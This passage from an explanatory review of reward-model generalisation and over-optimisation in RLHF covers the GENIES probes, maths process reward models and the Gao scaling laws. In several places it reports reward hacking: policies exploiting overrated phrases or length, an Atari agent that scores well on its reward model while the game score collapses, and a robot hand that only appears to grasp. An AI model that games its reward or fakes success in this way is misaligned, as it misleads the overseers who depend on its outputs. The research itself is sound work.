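They built 69 distribution shifts, each with a training set (the source) and a test set (the target). The shifts fall into eight categories. Six contain "extreme" shifts, which change the subject, the difficulty, the quality of the responses, the language or format, the context, or how much the task resembles internet text. The other two contain probes for particular mistakes. In nearly all the datasets, each example pairs a response that clearly follows the instruction with one that clearly doesn't. ChatGPT wrote much of the material,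 and an undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels.

The main reward model was LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters.

A reward model may misjudge Spanish answers because it learned the wrong thing from the English ones, or only because the underlying language model knows little Spanish. To separate these causes, Clymer and colleagues divide by what the same language model achieves when it trains on the target:

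elicitation = accuracy after source training / accuracy after target training

The denominator is the best result from any of seven training methods on at most 650 target examples. Unlike the transfer ratio used above for preference datasets, elicitation does not subtract the 50% that guessing would achieve, so its values look higher. After training on Python programming, LLaMA-30B had 84% accuracy and 87% elicitation on US history, which implies about 97% after target training. The transfer ratio would be roughly 0.73. (The paper's appendix puts the accuracy at about 90%.)

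The measure can also be too harsh, because training on the target data may teach a new skill instead of drawing out an existing one. The researchers suspect this happened with some puzzles. LLaMA-7B reached 99% on hard ordering puzzles after training on them, and it seems unfair to expect that from a model trained on something else.

### Good results on distant subjects

The transfer from Python to US history is impressive because the two have almost nothing in common. Training on Python also gave 96% elicitation on a version of Python with altered syntax. In another test, the model trained on easy Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles, and scored 75% when judging much harder ones. The paper calls this figure accuracy in one place and elicitation in another.

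For comparison, the researchers used a rule that involves no preference training. It picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose words are more predictable on average under the pretrained language model. On the extreme shifts, the fine-tuned reward model was right about 81% of the time and the rule about 74%, so most of the reward model's apparent success could be achieved without preference training. These accuracies are estimated from the paper's averages for each method and for random guessing, assuming that target-trained accuracy is close to 100%, as it is for most shifts.

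### Probes that separate the criteria

The probes use cases in which following the instruction conflicts with something that usually goes along with it. In one example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and to use no capital letters, but the prompt also says that answering in capitals would earn $100. Following the instruction still means avoiding capitals, even though the money might tempt a person and internet text contains many people who respond to incentives.

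On the probes as a whole, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was only about 51% by the same rough calculation. Clymer and colleagues also tested models from the extreme shifts on some of the probes. This table gives the accuracy in per cent:

| Trained on | Probe | Reward model | Lower-perplexity rule | After target training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8 | 40.7 | 93.9 |
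| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4 | 18.4 | 95.2 |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4 | 13.8 | 100.0 |
| Maths | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6 | 48.3 | 91.9 |
| Raven's matrices | Reasoning questions that people tend to get wrong | 13.2 | 36.8 | 100.0 |
| Raven's matrices | Going along with the user | 94.4 | 51.6 | 96.8 |

The Python-trained model that did so well on US history usually chose the correct answer even when the instruction asked for an incorrect one. This suggests that it had learned to reward something like accuracy or helpfulness. On ordinary history questions, that criterion and instruction-following favour the same answer, so the 84% score doesn't show which one the model had learned. Distinguishing them requires pairs of answers on which the two criteria disagree, and testing on a subject further from Python wouldn't help without such pairs.

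The last row is an odd exception. A model trained on abstract puzzles resisted going along with the user, while one trained on more natural data (general instructions and exam questions) did worse, scoring about 40% on the same probe. Perhaps the puzzles gave the first model no opportunity to learn that agreeable answers are good.

### The preference for predictable text

Across the 69 shifts, the reward model tended to do well where the lower-perplexity rule did well, with a correlation of 0.7. The two also tended to get the same examples wrong. The reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of pairs and with the correct label on only 66%.

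The reward model has no built-in preference for predictable text, since its final scoring layer starts with random values and reversing the labels would reverse its preferences. The obvious explanation for its learned preference is that perplexity is a spurious feature. Bad answers are often harder to predict than good ones, and picking the response with lower perplexity is correct in 78% of the training pairs for the extreme shifts.

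Clymer and colleagues tested this explanation, and it did not hold up well. If reward models learned the rule from their training pairs, they should rely on it more when it works better on those pairs, but the correlation was only 0.2. The researchers also trained on datasets where the rule is usually wrong. A model that had learned from perplexity should then have preferred unpredictable text, and the correlation across test sets should have turned negative. Instead it disappeared. (Some of these datasets were so narrow that the models may have picked up on a repeated word or phrase instead.)

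The researchers suggest instead that training draws on whatever features were common in the pretraining text. Characters such as the helpful expert or the agreeable friend appear constantly on the internet, so a reward model may learn to reward them more easily than it learns to reward following instructions. They describe their evidence for this as weak. The overlap with the lower-perplexity rule is well established for these models, but the reason is still unclear.

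### Larger models and the fifteen hardest shifts

The researchers repeated the tests on models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts, and improved faster than the rule did. On average, they did no better on the probes, and their mistakes overlapped more with the rule's. Someone who looked only at the extreme shifts would have concluded that scale was solving the problem.

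Fifteen of the 69 shifts make up the GENIES benchmark. The researchers chose them for variety and because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, so the results are not typical of the full set. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated as above, for LoRA and for mass mean shift, the best method they tried. Mass mean shift scores new responses using the difference between the model's average internal activations on good and bad responses. "Mixed" training data consists of general instructions and exam questions.

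| Trained on | Tested on | LoRA | Mass mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| History in a textbook | History in fiction | 98% | 97% |
| Mixed | Answers in Spanish | 86% | 87% |
| Easy instructions | Hard instructions | 83% | 81% |
| Easy programming | Hard programming | 72% | 69% |
| Raven's matrices | US history | 72% | 84% |
| Mixed | Ordering puzzles | 71% | 68% |
| Mixed | Raven's matrices | 61% | 70% |
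| Mixed | Common misconceptions | 64% | 54% |
| Mixed | Wish for survival or influence | 64% | 54% |
| Maths | Popularity of comments in a debate forum | 59% | 55% |
| Mixed | Rewards for disobeying | 50% | 49% |
| Mixed | Going along with the user | 40% | 73% |
| Low-quality answers | High-quality answers | 21% | 34% |
| Mixed | Requests for a wrong answer | 5% | 6% |
| Good answers are shorter | Good answers are longer | 0% | 61% |

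Even mass mean shift stayed near or below chance on six of the fifteen. One of the six, the debate forum, is a poor test of the method because the undergraduate checker agreed with only 61% of its labels, but the other five are clearer failures.

Reward models generalised better from easy to hard tasks than they did on the probes. The result on response quality is more worrying. The model was trained with LoRA to choose bad answers over even worse ones. When it then had to choose between better answers, it picked the worse one about four times out of five. Clymer and colleagues included this shift because people might one day train reward models on answers they can evaluate and use them on answers too good for people to evaluate.

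A few target examples sometimes made a large difference. Replacing about six of the 650 training examples with examples from the probe for going along with the user greatly improved accuracy on that probe. But a model trained on data that favoured shorter answers still preferred them even when 10% of the examples favoured longer ones.

### Are the probes too artificial?

These results may exaggerate the problem. At least one probe is unrealistic, since few users offer a chatbot $100 to disobey them. The researchers also used models from 2023, trained them on a few hundred examples from narrow sources, and compressed them in a way that probably reduced their accuracy somewhat. Developers now train on far larger and more varied collections of preferences, and could easily include some requests for wrong answers. The experiment with six examples suggests that this might fix the failures on several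 probes.

It would fix them only because the developers knew what to include. For tasks that people can't judge, nobody could provide the six correct labels. Artificial cases are also hard to avoid when testing which criterion a model has learned, because the rival criteria mostly agree on natural data. Unusual cases may also become common once a policy trains against the reward model. Clymer and colleagues point out that the reward model would then have to generalise well in the worst case as well as on average.

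A stronger objection is that the models are old. The scaling results cover only one order of magnitude, and they can't show how a reward model from 2026 would do on these probes. Newer benchmarks do suggest that a related weakness persists. The leading model on *RewardBench 2* often missed precise constraints, and the best one on *RMGAP* often failed to pick the response that suited the prompt. But these benchmarks test following subtle instructions, which is difficult in itself, while the responses in the GENIES probes differ obviously. The newer scores therefore don't show that current models would also prefer an answer in capitals when offered $100 for it.

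### Unseen exam questions

Maths and science problems are useful for studying how reward models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones, because researchers can check the answers. Reward models for reasoning come in two main kinds. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, and usually learns from whether the final answer is correct. A step-level reward model, also known as a process reward model, scores each step.

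In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds of model from GPT-4 on problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. For the step-level model, people labelled about 800,000 steps. To score a complete solution, the researchers multiplied together the model's probabilities that each step was correct.

They then tested both reward models on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining. GPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to each question, and each model picked one. For comparison, a majority vote picked the most common final answer.

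| Exam | Questions | Outcome model | Step-level model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The step-level model beat the majority vote on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although all its labels came from maths. The outcome model did worse than the majority vote on all three AP exams, and beat it overall only because of the AMC, a maths competition much like the training data.

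The tests contain few questions. The step-level model's lead over the majority vote is three questions in calculus and two in physics, and about 17 of its roughly 27 extra correct answers come from the AMC. Lightman and colleagues claim only that their model tolerates a modest shift, which seems right. AP Physics and AP Chemistry also involve a lot of calculation, so a model good at checking algebra could do well on them without knowing much science.

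### From easy maths to hard maths

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, more directly tested the hope described at the start of this section. MATH problems are divided into five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a reward model might generalise to hard problems better than a policy does.

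The results from choosing among finished solutions support this. The researchers used weighted voting, which counts each solution as a vote for its final answer, weighted by its score. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, this improved performance on the harder problems by 8 to 10% over an ordinary majority vote. The advantage was larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

Training a policy with the same kind of reward model helped much less. The table gives the percentage accuracy of policies with 7 billion parameters on 500 test problems. PRM800K and MetaMath are collections of maths solutions, and PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm.

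| Data and training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, fine-tuning on easy solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| PRM800K, PPO on easy problems with checked answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| PRM800K, PPO on all problems with the reward model | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath, fine-tuning on easy solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| MetaMath, PPO on easy problems with checked answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
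| MetaMath, PPO on all problems with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The 34.0% that Sun and colleagues emphasise beat the previous best of 33.0%, from a policy trained on every level, but nearly all the improvement came on easy problems. Judging from the overall averages, about 260 of the test problems are hard, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is three more problems solved, and the rise from 12.2% to 14.9% is seven. The versions that used the reward model on all problems solved only about two more hard ones than the versions trained on easy problems with checked answers. When the researchers used iterative DPO instead of PPO on all the MetaMath problems, accuracy on the hard ones fell to 10.7%.

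It also isn't clear how much the shift hurt these models. A policy fine-tuned on MetaMath solutions from all five levels solved 13.7% of the hard problems, slightly fewer than one fine-tuned on only the easy levels. If labels for hard problems help so little, models lose little by training without them. The weak results on hard problems may be due more to the size of the policy than to the reward model.

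A smaller test on programming agrees with the voting results. The researchers trained an outcome model on introductory problems and had it choose among 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter policy. Compared with taking the policy's single most likely program, this raised the share of problems fully solved from 6.0% to 10.7% on interview questions and from 1.0% to 3.0% on competition questions. There were only 100 competition questions, so the gain there is two problems.

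### Harder problems and newer models

ProcessBench measures step-level reward models directly. Experts marked the first error in machine-written maths solutions, and the F1 score combines how often a model finds that error with how often it recognises a correct solution as correct. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) gives these scores for some publicly available models:

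| Reward model | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| RLHFlow Mistral 8B | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| RLHFlow DeepSeek 8B | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Scores on the two olympiad-level sets are about a quarter to a half of those on school maths. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), the benchmark's creators concluded that existing step-level models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. They also found that these models did worse than ordinary language models prompted to critique a solution.

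Part of the drop occurs because olympiad solutions are harder to check whatever a model was trained on, so it isn't all a failure of transfer. Liu and colleagues prompted general language models to judge whether solutions were correct, without training them for it on easy problems. OpenAI's o3 scored 96.5% on MATH problems and 84.5% on OlympiadBench, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 90.7% to 67.0%. Researchers could find out how much of the drop comes from training on easy problems by comparing the reward model with one trained on olympiad problems, as the elicitation measure does.

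The choice of training data matters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on solutions to MATH problems beat the Skywork model of the same size on both olympiad sets, although its average score was slightly lower.

Training on something other than maths has also helped a little. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a step-level model on synthetic symbolic problems and tested it on ProcessBench. Its F1 score rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000, which the paper calls a weak but nontrivial signal. The paper also shows that finding the first error is difficult even for recent models. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly in 100 of the synthetic solutions, but identified the first error in only 82.5% of them.

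### From mathematics to other fields

*VersaPRM* (2025) tested step-level models outside maths, using 150 exam questions from each of 14 subjects, including law, history and biology. The test covered four publicly available models trained on maths and two that the research team had trained itself. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, maths training carried over to closely related subjects such as physics and chemistry, but performance declined significantly in psychology and history. This fits the earlier exam results, where the successful transfers were also to subjects that involve calculation.

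It also contrasts with the transfer from Python to US history in GENIES, but the tasks differ. Each GENIES history pair contained one clearly good and one clearly bad response. A step-level model has to check each step of an argument. For a history question, that often means knowing whether a factual claim is true, and training on algebra gives a model little practice at that.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, asked whether the advantage of step-level models extends beyond maths. They trained outcome and step-level models on the same 14 subjects, so they were not testing maths-trained models on new material. They reproduced the usual step-level advantage in maths, but across the 14 subjects, ordinary outcome models did as well as step-level ones. Outcome models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were the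 most reliable.

They give two reasons. A language model labelled the individual steps and made errors, which hurt the ordinary step-level models in particular. Longer solutions also give a step-level model more chances to go wrong. For example, if it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a flawless solution with 10 steps passes 82% of the time, but one with 50 steps passes only 36%. A solution that corrects an earlier mistake may also fail, because the model stops at the first error.

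Reward models that write out their reasoning also tend to do better on unfamiliar problems. Liu and colleagues collected direct comparisons between these models and ones that don't write out their reasoning, with both starting from the same language model. On new kinds of problem, the models that write out their reasoning led by 3 to 9 points. On physics questions, for instance, they raised the policy's accuracy to about 73%, compared with about 64% for the others. But they led by almost as much on familiar problems, by 2 to 8 points. They seem to be better judges in general, and these comparisons provide little evidence that their performance drops less when the subject changes.

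## Training a policy against the reward model

In most of the tests described so far, the responses were chosen before the reward model scored them. In reinforcement learning, the scores influence which responses the policy produces next. Some responses score highly because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, but the policy gets the same reward either way. Training therefore shifts the policy towards responses whose scores are especially likely to be too high.

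Accuracy on fixed pairs can hide this problem. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that the reward model hugely overrates. Only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs include such a response, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 points, too little to notice. However, best-of-64 sampling picks a response with the phrase about 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can go further, because the policy writes the phrase more often after each update. Eventually almost every response may contain it, even though the reward model's accuracy on the original pairs would be unchanged.

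### Early examples from video games and summaries

Borja Ibarz and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with Atari games, where the game score shows how well an agent is doing. They took the fully trained reward model from their best run, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while the game score plummeted. The reward model had presumably judged the first agent's behaviour well, since that run was successful. But the new agent found other behaviour that the model overrated, and no new feedback arrived to correct the model.

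Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the starting policy than others. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. One of the most heavily optimised policies wrote long, poor summaries full of odd mannerisms, though they still gave the gist of the post.

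This is direct evidence because people judged the results, but it covers only one reward model and one task. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, has the same problem. In best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries, choosing by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner than choosing by any of the study's reward models, and at a much lower level.

### How far has the policy moved?

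To compare light and heavy optimisation, researchers usually measure the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, the distance has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking all the responses the policy might write by their score, where u is the share of responses that a given one beats. For a single random response, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the density of u is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the chosen responses, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

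For n = 64, the distance is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. For n = 1,000, it is 5.9 nats, and each doubling of n beyond that adds about 0.7.

The best-of-n formula for KL divergence doesn't depend on the reward model's quality. A reward model that gave every possible response an arbitrary score would also move the policy by 3.2 nats at n = 64. So KL divergence measures how far the outputs have moved but not whether they have improved.

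KL divergence from the starting policy is also a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Stiennon and colleagues' heavily optimised policy was 250 nats from its starting point, and best-of-n sampling would need about 10^109 responses to get that far. But when best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labelers judged them about equally good, even though reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

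### A second reward model in place of the labelers

Measuring these curves with people is expensive, because every new policy needs new labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by treating the scores of a second, "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and then optimised policies against these models. They could check the gold score at any point without collecting new human labels.

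The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score since the start, these formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the curve turn down sooner. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain disappears entirely at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning declines more slowly relative to its own peak.

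Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. It predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They acknowledge that their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In one test, training on four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times did not improve it.

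The larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the learned score and the gold score was also nearly the same. The comparison covered only two policy sizes, so this may not be a general rule. The researchers warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

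### Why the true score falls

Random error alone would not necessarily make outputs worse. Suppose the learned score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. When optimisation raises the learned score by one point, the gold score rises on average by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises by half a point for each point gained on the learned score. The learned score exaggerates the improvement, but more optimisation still helps. A fall in the gold score must therefore come from a different kind of noise or from some other cause.

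Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, the longer answer might be better in every training pair, so the reward model learns to reward length. Past some length, extra words stop improving the answer but still raise the score. They attribute most of the β term to failures like this. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because it measures the two scores but doesn't identify what the policy exploited.

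The gold model was built from the same family of language models as the smaller reward models, so they may share some errors. If both overrate confident-sounding answers, for instance, the gold score could keep rising after a person would have noticed a problem. The measured peaks could therefore come later than they would with human judges.

### Later tests of the curves

Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so these results don't show which formula is right.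 Correcting for length in the training objective didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The intuition is that M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, and the best of that many random draws improves very slowly as M grows.

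They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. For each learned model, they found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. With the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because √log M and log M fit almost equally well, the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.

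Their theory also suggests that K should grow in line with log M, so doubling the preference data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra movement. This is a useful warning against optimising much harder after a modest increase in data, but it is harder to use as an exact limit. The theory also depends on how informative the training comparisons are about new prompts, which developers don't know in advance.

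Aouad and colleagues increased the data by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so the results still need confirmation in real training runs.

Some runs show no sign of over-optimisation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge to reward a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions with an answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy through all 100 training steps. Responses became longer, but this did not raise the reward. Each run tested the judge on 25,600 samples from the policy as it changed, which is more informative than another fixed benchmark. Still, 100 steps is a short run, and the policy might have found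 errors in the judge if training had continued.

### What the KL penalty can do

To see what the KL penalty does, suppose the overrated phrase from the earlier example adds 3 points to a response's score, and all responses without it score the same. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the phrase's original odds by e^(3/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty.

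With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, a phrase that the reward model overrates by 3 points becomes about 20 times as likely, rising from 0.1% to 2% of responses. With β = 0.5 it appears in about 29%, and with β = 0.1 in nearly all. The penalty limits responses that really are 3 points better in the same way, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the error also suppresses real improvements.

Stiennon and colleagues also use the penalty to encourage the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of output. This can be valuable even when the reward model is accurate.

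Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by repeating reinforcement learning at several penalty strengths. The penalty stopped the policy sooner, but policies that had moved the same distance got the same gold score at every strength. The penalty did raise the learned score at a given distance, which made that score a more misleading guide to the gold score. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to stopping training early, but caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

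If that is right, developers still have to work out when to stop training. They can't rely on the reward model's score, because it may keep rising after the policy has started to get worse. They need occasional checks by people, or by another measure that the policy is not being trained to maximise.

### Nemotron-Cascade

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how these problems appeared when a team at NVIDIA developed language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The team trained the models in stages, beginning with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Later stages covered following precise instructions, maths and programming, mostly with rewards that a program could check.

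The team's reward model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on 82,000 preference pairs. When the researchers included prompts unlike those in its training data, the policy's training often became unstable or collapsed, which they attribute to inaccurate or misleading rewards. They therefore took all the prompts for this stage from the reward model's training set, leaving out maths and competitive programming, where a program could give a more reliable reward. In early experiments, including maths prompts had lowered performance by 2% on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems.

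This seems to conflict with LeVine and colleagues' finding that changes to the prompt matter less than changes to the response. But their test used a fixed set of summaries, whereas in reinforcement learning an unfamiliar prompt also leads the policy to write unfamiliar responses. A small loss of accuracy can then influence thousands of updates. Wang and colleagues don't give detailed results for the unstable runs, so it is unclear how unfamiliar a prompt has to be before training becomes unstable.

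They also used reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to train another policy. The largest scored only slightly higher than the smallest on the original RewardBench (95.2% against 92.0%). But during training, the scores given by the 7B model rose mainly because the policy wrote longer answers, while lengths stayed much more stable with the 72B model. The policy trained with the larger model did better on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, with style adjusted for, and scored about 3% higher on AIME25.

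The researchers conclude that larger reward models handle unfamiliar outputs better, which fits Gao and colleagues' result. But the 72B model was also more accurate on the ordinary benchmark, so some of its advantage may come from higher accuracy overall rather than a smaller drop under shift.

Training against the 7B reward model needed extra measures to stay stable. With a small KL penalty in every run, averaging the training loss differently and limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. The Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, though the increase was smaller after adjusting for style. Training against the 72B reward model was already stable, and a run with none of these measures, including the KL penalty, scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than one with all of them.

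The reward model's scores on unfamiliar text sometimes gave the policy a useful incentive. When the policy ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, the team sent the unfinished text to the reward model, which had never trained on anything like it. The reward model usually gave this text a low score, which discouraged excessively long reasoning. The team wrote a separate rule to discourage the policy from mixing other languages into answers to English prompts. The rule gave such answers a score 10 points below the lowest score in the batch.

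### Shifted outputs or bad labels?

Even without distribution shift, a reward model can predict its labelers perfectly and still reward the wrong thing if the labelers make systematic mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball without doing so. The people giving feedback couldn't see the difference, so a more accurate model of their judgements would not have helped.

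One way to tell whether errors come from distribution shift or from the labels is to show the policy's latest outputs to the original labelers. If they dislike outputs that the reward model scores highly, the model has failed to predict their judgments, and distribution shift is a likely reason. If they like the outputs but better-informed judges don't, the labels are wrong.

By this test, the over-optimised Reddit summaries look like a failure of prediction, because labelers rejected summaries that the reward model rated highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports what looks more like a failure of the labels. Its policy copied heavily from the source text, and the labelers liked this, but the researchers considered the summaries fairly poor. In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, the labels can't be wrong, because the gold model supplies both the labels and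 the true score. This isolates the reward model's errors but leaves out labeling errors, which may matter just as much in practice.

Random mistakes in the labels seem less dangerous than systematic ones, such as a shared preference for copied text, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons. When Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change 33.6% of the labels in one test, the gold score still rose with the amount of data in much the same way, although the formula fitted a little less closely.

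Nemotron-Cascade trained an 8B model that could answer with or without visible reasoning. Training it against the reward model raised its Arena-Hard score from 70.0 to 90.1, but its score on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions such as a word limit, fell from 70.8 to 50.1. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model encouraged qualities people like, which could conflict with strict constraints, and that the training prompts overlapped in content with those in IFEval.

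The drop may have occurred because the policy's responses were unfamiliar to the reward model, or because the original labelers cared more about a pleasant answer than an exact word count. Deciding between these explanations would require new labels on the policy's responses. Unfamiliar prompts are an unlikely cause, since the prompts came from the reward model's training data. The team later added a training stage that used a program to check the constraints, and the final model scored 90.2 on IFEval.

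### Refreshing the reward model

The most direct way to handle a shifting policy is to collect new comparisons as it changes. Developers pause training, draw responses from the current policy, ask people to compare them, and retrain the reward model on the old and new pairs. They then resume training the policy with the updated reward model. If the policy has found a phrase that the reward model overrates, labelers see many examples of it and can rank them lower.

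*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) distinguishes offline, periodic and online versions of RLHF. In the online version, every policy update uses the latest reward model, so the policy has less time to exploit a mistake in an older one.

Stiennon and colleagues updated their reward model in large batches. They trained the final version on roughly 65,000 pairs of summaries, about 12,000 of which included at least one summary from a policy trained against the previous version. Including these pairs may partly explain why the final reward model worked as well as it did. But they also changed their data collection and training procedures along the way, so the results don't show how much these pairs helped.

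The full set of comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7B policy took about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). A refresh needs fewer labels, but they must be for the current policy's outputs, so developers can't collect them all in advance.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k successive reward models each guide an equal part of the total distance d, and each part follows the original curve from its beginning, the final gold score increases by

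β d log k

At the distance where a single run would peak, the formula gives a gold score of βd. Replacing the reward model once, halfway along, would therefore raise that score by log 2, or 69%. This estimate is probably too high. Each new reward model restarts the curve at the point where its slope is infinite, and the researchers don't trust the formula there. They also assumed that α and β would stay the same for each new reward model, and they did not test the prediction.

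The other evidence is indirect. The frozen reward model in the Atari experiment shows what can happen without fresh feedback. Lin and colleagues used the same reward model for two rounds of training, and nearly all the improvement came in the first round, though diminishing returns could also explain this.

Several projects from 2026 try to keep the reward model up to date with the policy without collecting many new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representations, which change as the policy does, and reports significant improvements for little extra computation. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model itself at every step, using groups of responses from the current policy. These updates are self-supervised, so they add no new human judgements. They may keep the scores consistent on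 new kinds of output, but it is less clear how they would correct an error that the reward model already makes confidently.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to write critiques of responses and uses a second model to score the critiques. Because the critiques change during training, each step first updates the second model on examples with human feedback, then uses it to score the rest. This regularly checks the second model against human judgement, as long as the examples with human feedback still resemble what the first model writes.

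Refreshing the reward model with new labels can't correct systematic mistakes by the labellers. The 2019 summarisation project collected feedback while the policy was training, but the policy still ended up mostly copying. The labellers liked copied text, so each new round of labels would have reinforced the copying. To find out how much refreshing helps when the labels are sound, researchers could train two policies using the same number of labels, collect all the labels for one before training and some of the labels for the other during training, and have people judge the final policies.

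## What theory says about when a learned reward transfers

From new comparisons, a developer learns about the text that labelers see, but has to make assumptions about how all other text relates to it. Theorists state these assumptions explicitly and derive their consequences. Even unlimited comparisons leave some properties of a reward undetermined. Several criteria may fit the training pairs equally well, and an error that is rare in training may become common in use.

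Most of the results are worst-case guarantees. A reward model can do much better than its guarantee, so a weak guarantee is not evidence of bad transfer.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

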